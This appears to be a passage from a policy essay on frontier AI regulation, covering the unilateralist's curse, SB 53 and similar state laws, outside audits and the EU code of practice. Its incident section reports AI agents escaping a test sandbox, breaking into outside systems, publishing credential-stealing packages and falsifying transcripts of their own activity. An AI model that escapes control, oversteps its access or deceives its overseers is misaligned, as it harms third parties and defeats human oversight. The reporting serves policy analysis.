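Klosko objects that Schmidtz assumes risk can be measured objectively. Even if a state may stop people from doing dangerous things, it needs a further right to decide what counts as dangerous. John Locke thought this right came from consent, with each person agreeing to accept the majority's decision because people are biased in their own favour. But most citizens have never given such consent.

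In *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, Klosko (1998) tries to justify the right without relying on consent. He follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that political authority requires people to act on the state's judgement instead of their own. For example, a woman who thinks driving on the left is more efficient must still drive on the right if the law requires it, although she may keep her opinion. Klosko argues that the principle of fairness gives the state this authority over goods that are indispensable and that require large numbers of people to follow a common plan. If everyone chose their own contribution, national defence could collapse, which would be unacceptable in a way that the end of the loudspeaker broadcasts would not.

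Klosko limits this authority to decisions that citizens reach by reasonably fair democratic procedures. In his example, a citizen who prefers a volunteer army to a draft can argue for volunteers before the government decides. If the government chooses a draft, he must comply, though he may keep campaigning against it. By this reasoning, OpenAI was entitled to lobby for federal rules instead of SB 1047 but would have had to obey the bill if Newsom had signed it. The bill's supporters likewise had to accept the veto.

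The argument fits AI imperfectly, because a military draft fails if too few people serve, while a safeguard on one company's model can protect the public even if no other company has one. Locke's point about bias is more useful. A developer earns money from releasing a model while other people bear much of the possible loss, so it should not be the only judge of the risk. A government isn't neutral either, so its authority to decide doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Newsom began his veto message by praising California's AI industry, which he said included 32 of the world's 50 leading companies, and a governor has obvious reasons to keep such firms in the state.

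A later California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. Some of SB 1047's duties would have reduced this problem by producing evidence. An auditor or another laboratory could have used a developer's test records to check the developer's claim that a model was harmless. A sceptical developer has less reason to object to keeping those records than to a ban on release, because the records cost less and might prove it right.

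### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer were honest and careful, letting each one decide alone could lead to too much risk. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects the others. They show that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

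The idea resembles the winner's curse in auctions, the starting point of *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016). The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the first firm to release a dangerous model is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41 per cent. With ten such developers, it would be about 65 per cent.

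Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. One way to apply it is to require several firms to approve a release. The table shows how this would work for the five developers, assuming that each also has a 10 per cent chance of judging a safe model to be dangerous.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
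|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If every firm must agree before a model is released, the most nervous firm can block a safe one. A majority rule makes this mistake rare, and also the opposite mistake of releasing a dangerous model. Likewise, if any American state could in effect keep a model off the national market, the most alarmed state would decide for all fifty. This supports OpenAI's preference for federal rules, although the company did not make this argument.

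However, developers' errors are probably not independent, since the firms hire similar people, read the same research and often use similar tests. In the extreme case, all five rely on the same flawed test, so they are always wrong together. The chance of releasing a dangerous model is then 10 per cent under every rule in the table, so the curse disappears, but voting doesn't reduce the risk either. An outside evaluator with different methods would help more than a vote among firms that tend to make the same errors.

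Deferring to others can also suppress people who are right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that group members often keep quiet for fear of disapproval, and that deliberation can amplify a group's errors. He proposes changing incentives so that people reveal what they know. In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, adds that people may already conform enough by instinct, in which case a deliberate rule would make them conform too much.

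Excessive deference seems unlikely among AI developers, who compete to release models first. Silencing a sceptic who is right is a more serious danger, but a mandate need not do that, because a developer, like Raz's driver, can obey a rule and keep saying that it is foolish. The argument for waiting is also stronger when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot get them back after a mistake, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

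### The sceptical case since the veto

AI has advanced quickly since 2024, which weakens any objection that relied on slow progress. The AI incidents of 2026 have also made it harder to call every risk from autonomous models hypothetical. The strongest sceptical argument doesn't depend on slow progress or on the risks being hypothetical. It comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

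In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a well-tested theory to use instead. They added that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These arguments challenge the official in the earlier example, who cannot show a sceptical developer that the safeguard would lower the chance of disaster by 0.05 points rather than 0.01.

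Narayanan and Kapoor explained their view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt even very capable tools. They also doubt that developers can prevent most misuse by changing the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences such as email filters. In general, they prefer making society resilient to attacks over trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations.

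Their argument about probabilities also counts against a developer who is confident that the risk is small. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a company cannot claim to know that it is negligible. Lofgren's letter blurs the difference between having little evidence about a risk and having evidence that the risk is small. To support her statement about the lack of evidence, she cited a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues on models with openly available weights. They had found too little research to say how much such models add to the risks from older technology.

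Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. An email filter can block a fraudulent message in seconds, but a city cannot prepare for a new pathogen that quickly, and the people who would fall ill have not agreed to wait while the evidence improves. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy, so their position is a stronger objection to SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk than to its requirements to keep test records and report incidents.

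## State laws on disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept some of the bill's duties that produce evidence but dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its wording. All three laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors.

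### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

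A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles ten topics. These include how it decides that a model might be dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

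The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require developers to publish nearly the same information. The three laws differ more in their deadlines, in their enforcement and in who checks the developer's work.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
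| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

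In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, but New York's law does not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting.

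The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws have in effect become a national standard, because developers will want to operate in these states.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. In the earlier example with five developers, a free rider saves $6 million by skipping a measure, so a $1 million fine would not deter it. However, a developer can commit several violations, and a lawsuit by an attorney general may damage it more than the fine.

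### Publishing a safety plan

California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it made publication compulsory. The 2023 White House commitments had the same weakness. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around rules that require developers to publish and follow such frameworks.

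SB 53 requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer has a reason to promise less. Responsible Care had a similar flaw, since each chemical company chose its own pollution targets, but SB 53 at least allows penalties for broken promises.

A developer that honestly considers the danger remote can comply by publishing a minimal framework that explains why. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Klosko sets a similar standard for people who refuse a public good, requiring them to be sincere and have reasonable arguments. The developer can remain sceptical, but it must publish its reasons, which investors, insurers and rival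 scientists can then question.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. The law lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can use to write better rules later. A developer that says the evidence of danger is weak can hardly object to collecting more.

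A developer could object to being made to speak. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its services. Courts are more suspicious when a state demands opinions. In 2024, California lost twice on this point in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material.

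Neither case was about AI safety, but both suggest that SB 53 might be vulnerable where it requires developers to disclose disputed judgements, such as the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, rather than facts, such as the date of an incident. A developer that thinks such catastrophes are imaginary still has to publish how it would manage them. In the law's favour, the developer sets its own thresholds for danger, may redact trade secrets, and can say that it considers the risk negligible.

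The case for mandatory disclosure is mixed on the four questions a state should be able to answer before it compels a holdout. Disclosure serves the need for physical security, but a published framework protects people only if someone reads it and acts on it. A mandate seems necessary, because voluntary publication left gaps. The requirement is flexible enough to suit almost any honest holdout, but for the same reason it guarantees little safety. Compliance takes mostly staff time, and the work is fairly distributed, since the companies that already publish have the least extra to do.

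### Why a company keeps an incident quiet

Companies are less willing to volunteer incident reports than safety plans. A company that admits to an accident suffers embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while the report mostly helps others, since the company already knows what went wrong.

Suppose that five developers each have one incident. Reporting it would cost a developer $3 million in lost business and legal trouble, and the lesson would be worth $2 million to each of its four rivals. The developer that reports gets none of that $8 million benefit, so none of the five would report voluntarily. If all of them reported, each would gain $8 million from the others' reports and lose $3 million on its own, for a net gain of $5 million.

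A $1 million fine would not change this. Even a developer certain to be caught would save $2 million by hiding the incident, unless exposure hurt its reputation further. But a mandate reduces what a developer loses by reporting. When reports are voluntary, a company that admits to an accident looks more dangerous than a rival that conceals one. If everyone has to report, customers have less reason to single out a company that reports honestly.

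The people an incident harms also need to hear about it from the developer, because they may have to change passwords or shut down a system.

### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* compares what the company told European regulators about three of them. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported when the Australian government learned of the second of these.

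| Month | What the agents did | Whom OpenAI told |
|---|---|---|
| May | Flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | It did not report the incident to the European AI Office |
| June | Broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal | The Australian government did not know until September, and OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office |
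| July | Escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | It told the public and the AI Office |

The July incident was the most serious failure of control of the three. It began during an internal cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents got around barriers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified the transcripts of their own activity.

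Other developers had similar failures. According to the Institute, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google has revealed that Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May. If Google's rivals had heard about those tests promptly, they would have been warned before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have strengthened its barriers in time, but reporting systems are meant to spread such warnings.

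OpenAI's disclosure in July does not disprove the theory that companies under-report. Hugging Face, the victim, could have disclosed the incident itself, so OpenAI had less reason to stay silent than a company would after an accident inside one laboratory. OpenAI's reporting was also uneven across the three incidents.

### Gaps in the reporting duties

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in European law. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. But legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, before they added rules for the underlying models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

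The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly fit this definition. The company is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and lawyers seem to read "property" here as physical objects, which the agents did not damage. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a serious cybersecurity breach also counts, as it does under a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, but neither binds a court. The Institute finds the Commission's reading persuasive because the duty exists to keep regulators informed of major risks, but it worries that other companies will prefer a narrower reading.

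Another gap concerns models that a company never sells. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the attack. The Act probably covered the incident because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part. If a future attack involved only internal models, the developer could argue that it did not have to report it.

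American state law has a similar problem. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same four. Two of these, stolen weights and loss of control, count only if somebody is killed or injured. The third is catastrophic harm, meaning 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts might qualify as the fourth kind, but the developer would be the first to judge whether the risk had increased, and it would have a reason to say no.

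A foreign government could therefore steal a dangerous model without triggering a report. The difference between California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline matters little if the developer decides that an incident is not reportable. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests replacing these thresholds with events that anyone can observe, such as theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, or a cyberattack by a model. The developer would have to report these events whether or not they caused harm, along with near misses that it considered important to public safety. The Institute wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because more efficient training may soon produce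 dangerous models that fall below the law's computing threshold.

Broader definitions could cover too many incidents. The Institute cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something an evaluator would consider problematic. An emergency office could not study that many reports properly, and a developer could bury a serious one among thousands of trivial ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after the law passed, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

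Even when an incident qualifies, SB 53's reporting duty may not deliver the benefit that justifies it. The developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but not with other developers that have the same weakness. The public gets an anonymized annual summary. In the earlier example, the developer still bears some cost for reporting, but its rivals may never receive the lesson worth $8 million.

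Confidentiality is useful because a detailed public account could help an attacker and would make companies more reluctant to report. The Institute's proposal for confidential alerts to exposed developers would preserve most of that protection while letting those developers learn from the incident. The Institute also suggests that Europe could copy aviation, where people who report safety problems can be protected from sanctions. In the example, this would reduce the $3 million cost of reporting instead of raising the fine for failing to report.

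Incident reporting does best on the four questions. It helps protect people who depend on systems such as hospitals and government services, and the events of 2026 show that voluntary reporting is unreliable. The form of the present duty needs work, mainly because it covers too little. Filing a short confidential report is also a small burden. A developer that is right that the danger is small will rarely have to file one, so the duty burdens a sincere sceptic less than a careless rival.

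### Outside auditors

A developer writes its own framework, conducts its own risk assessments and decides which incidents to report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from trusting what developers say to verifying it.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy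 to the state.

Some lawmakers questioned whether there would be enough competent auditors. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Partly in response to Anthropic, lawmakers amended the bill to clarify the auditors' qualifications and how company secrets would be protected. They also delayed its effective date by a year.

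The audit checks whether a company follows its framework and the law's publication rules, but does not directly assess whether a model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year, while one with a more ambitious framework could fail for missing a target that the weak framework doesn't include.

Experts generally favour both outside audits and incident reporting. In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 specialists about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Sharing information about incidents, third-party audits of models before release and risk assessments before release received the broadest support. The survey recorded opinions from before the incidents of 2026 and could not show whether any of these measures works. Audits of models before release also differ from an annual check on a company's paperwork.

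Outside certification in the chemical industry had no clear average effect on pollution or accidents, which is a reason for caution about audits. Illinois has one advantage over that programme, because its attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, and an auditor's findings may help prove the case. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

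Audits are harder to justify to an honest holdout than incident reports are. An audit protects physical security only if the framework it checks would protect it. A developer that assesses its own models has a reason to play down the danger, so some outside check seems necessary, but this is a better argument for having outsiders examine the evidence about danger than for having them check compliance, as Illinois chose to do. An audit also costs more than a report, although it is reasonable for a company that creates a risk to pay to have it checked. If a developer could show that another form of outside review revealed more, the state would have little reason to insist on this one.

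### Massachusetts and the four-month evaluation

In 2026 the Massachusetts Senate considered a stricter proposal, described in The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Large developers would have to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. Unlike the Illinois audit, these evaluations would examine the models themselves. The proposal was part of a broader economic development bill, and in September a conference committee still had to decide whether to keep it.

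PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and AI safety groups supported the bill's language, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. In August, OpenAI wrote to the committee and to State Senator Barry Finegold, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

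OpenAI's request shows fairly clearly that it disputes the form and amount of outside checks, and is not a holdout who sees no benefit in them. By recommending the Illinois law, it accepted the aim and the principle of a yearly outside check. Its alternative would make the checks less frequent, narrow what they examine, and give developers similar rules in both states. One compliance audit should also cost less than three evaluations of powerful models, but that does not prove that cost was the motive.

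Google's opposition alone does not show whether it objected to the aim, the frequency, the cost or the overlap with other laws. Anthropic's support does not prove that it acted in the public interest either. A developer that already pays for outside evaluations would have fewer new expenses than its rivals, so a mandate could give it an advantage. It might also sincerely want the protection and fear being the only company to pay for it.

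The complaint about overlap is reasonable when two states demand separate reports on the same facts. New York and Illinois, like California, partly address it by letting developers meet some duties through an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required outside audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft released by two representatives in June 2026 would have gone further and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. By late November none of the federal proposals had become law, so the overlap was among state laws.

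President Trump has also tried to discourage state rules through a December 2025 executive order that allowed the government to threaten states with the loss of federal funds. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits this pressure with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the pressure did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

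A second compliance audit would add little if the Illinois auditor had already examined the same framework, but an evaluation of the models would produce new information. Developers have a better objection to the schedule, since there is no evidence that evaluations are needed every four months rather than every six. One amendment in the Massachusetts Legislature would have required an updated risk report every 180 days and an independent audit once a year.

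A developer can train and use a dangerous model internally between annual audits, as OpenAI's unreleased model showed. But if audits are more frequent, evaluators may spend much of the year repeating tests on models that have hardly changed. A legislature could require a yearly evaluation, plus another whenever a developer trains a substantially more capable model or begins using one widely inside the company. This rule would require fewer evaluations of developers whose models changed slowly, saving them money, without letting faster developers wait until the following year to be evaluated.

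## The EU code of practice: a binding duty with a choice of means

In Massachusetts, legislators and developers argued over how often outsiders should test a model. The EU AI Act leaves out most details of that kind. It requires every company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in Europe to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do this. Companies may use other methods, but they must show that those methods are adequate.

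### The Act and the code

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The Act treats the most capable ones as posing systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware that runs them, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists the main dangers as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to basic rights, and AI acting outside human control.

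The code turns these broad duties into specific practices. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Providers that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, identify systemic risks, and develop scenarios of how those risks could cause harm.

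In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) describes what changes if a company doesn't sign.

| | Company that signs and follows the code | Company that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | The same | The same |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By other adequate means, which it must report and explain to the AI Office |
| Supervision | The AI Office mainly checks that it is following the code | It may get more requests for information and for access to its models |
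| Fines | The Commission may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has kept | No reduction for following the code |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, suggests that a company that doesn't sign the code write a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code. A company may also sign some of the chapters, and it then gets the advantages of signing only for those chapters.

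Signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies. The Commission's guidelines reserve a presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that will eventually replace the code, although the law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), describes the code as giving signatories that presumption.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, since refusing brings extra work. Most of that work is easy to defend, because officials who know less about a company's methods have to ask more questions. The possible discount on fines for signatories is harder to defend. If two companies take equally good precautions and commit the same violation, the one that signed shouldn't pay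 less just because it signed. The Commission could avoid this by giving companies that don't sign the same credit for equivalent measures.

### Meta and xAI

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act requires. He also predicted that it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

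xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. In a post on X, it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were very harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Neither company presented itself as an honest holdout about safety. xAI accepted the safety chapter and objected to the rest. Kaplan complained that the code goes beyond the Act, which is an objection to the form and amount of what it requires, and he didn't deny that advanced models can be dangerous. His complaint would be more persuasive if it identified which of the code's safety measures the Act does not require. Meta did join a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026, while warning against unnecessary regulatory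 complexity, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. The 21 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was still not on the list, nor was Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. Many of the other signatories are small firms to which the safety chapter does not apply, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many dangerous models the code covers.

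### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

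These fines are much larger than those in the American state laws. A developer with €500 million in revenue could have to pay €15 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the example with five developers, the free rider saves 6 million by skipping a measure. A fine of 15 million would deter it if it thought the chance of paying was above 40 per cent.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed they had gone to more than 30 companies but did not name them. Most of the requests seem to have had little to do with catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that these companies had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal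 talks with the AI Office. The AI Office sent separate questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release to developers of some of the most advanced models.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in Europe, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler adds that the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These could help it check what developers report about themselves.

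The Commission then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their precautions. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

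On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. Both companies have faced scrutiny despite signing the whole code. The Commission has kept the list of recipients secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has had more questions than they have.

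The proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. This question is separate from the gap in the definition of a reportable incident. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions. If the lawmakers are right, a developer could choose its own safeguards during testing without having to show anyone that they were adequate.

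The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei thinks is far too few. The office also took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following American export control orders. Letting companies choose their methods makes the staff shortage worse, because officials must understand each alternative before they can judge it. In an open letter, several European groups asked the EU to build up its ability to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

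### Arguing about the method without escaping the duty

The Act offers a practical answer to the specification problem by requiring protection but letting developers choose its form. A developer that thinks the code's approach to securing model weights is badly designed can build something different and explain why it works equally well, but it may not leave the weights unprotected while the argument continues.

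Suppose following the code costs a developer 10, while its own method protects people equally well and costs 7. If explaining the method to the AI Office costs 2, the developer will use it and save 1. If the explanation costs 4, the developer will sign the code instead and lose the possible saving of 3. Officials therefore have a reason to keep the paperwork short for developers with good alternatives.

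But short paperwork also lowers the cost of cheating. A free rider might spend 1 on a measure that protects nobody and 2 on a persuasive explanation, for a total of 3. A real measure would cost it 6, net of its own benefit, so the sham leaves it 3 better off if the AI Office accepts it. Letting developers choose their means therefore works only if officials can recognise a bad substitute.

The Act does less to settle disputes about the amount of protection. Someone must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, because the word "adequate" does not specify a level. The gap analysis makes the code the natural benchmark, so a company that considers the code excessive must start by comparing its own measures with the code's. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary benefits even less, since it may choose a cheaper way to comply but must still comply.

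### Variances in American workplaces

Since the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, American employers have been able to apply to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for a permanent variance, which lets them use their own method instead of following a federal safety standard. The employer must prove it is more likely than not that its method will keep workers as safe and healthy as the standard would. It must also tell its workers about the application, and they can take part in a hearing.

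Tunnelling contractors have used this procedure. Workers who dig in compressed air must return to normal pressure slowly to avoid decompression sickness, and OSHA's standard contains decades-old tables for how long this should take. OSHA has allowed several contractors to follow French tables from 1992 instead, because the contractors had evidence that these protect workers at least as well.

OSHA regulates millions of workplaces but has granted only a handful of permanent variances in most recent years. An employer that can't prove its method is equally safe has little reason to apply, so the low number doesn't show that OSHA turns down most good applications. It suggests that, unlike the easy vaccine exemptions, an exception with a demanding standard of proof need not undermine the rule.

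Thinking that a hazard is exaggerated or a standard too expensive does not qualify an employer for a permanent variance. Employers that cannot meet a new standard in time, for example because they lack trained staff or equipment, can apply for a temporary variance. They must protect their workers in the meantime and have a plan for complying. The Commission similarly offered to help providers that expected difficulties when the AI Act's duties began, if they told it how and when they would comply.

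The European arrangement gives developers more freedom because an AI provider can choose its own method and defend it later, while an American employer generally needs permission before it departs from a standard. The Commission's guidelines also do not set a standard of proof as precise as "more likely than not". Approval in advance would be safer for measures whose failure would be irreversible, such as protecting the weights of a very dangerous model, but it could delay better methods while officials studied them.

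Equivalence is also harder to prove for AI. Doctors can compare two sets of decompression tables by counting the cases of decompression sickness under each, but nobody can compare safeguards against a catastrophe that way. A developer would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether skilled testers can break each safeguard. If the developer has the burden of proof, it loses when this evidence is inconclusive, even if its method is better. That hinders innovation, but the alternative is to make the public bear the risk of an untested substitute.

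### Cakes in return for clean paths

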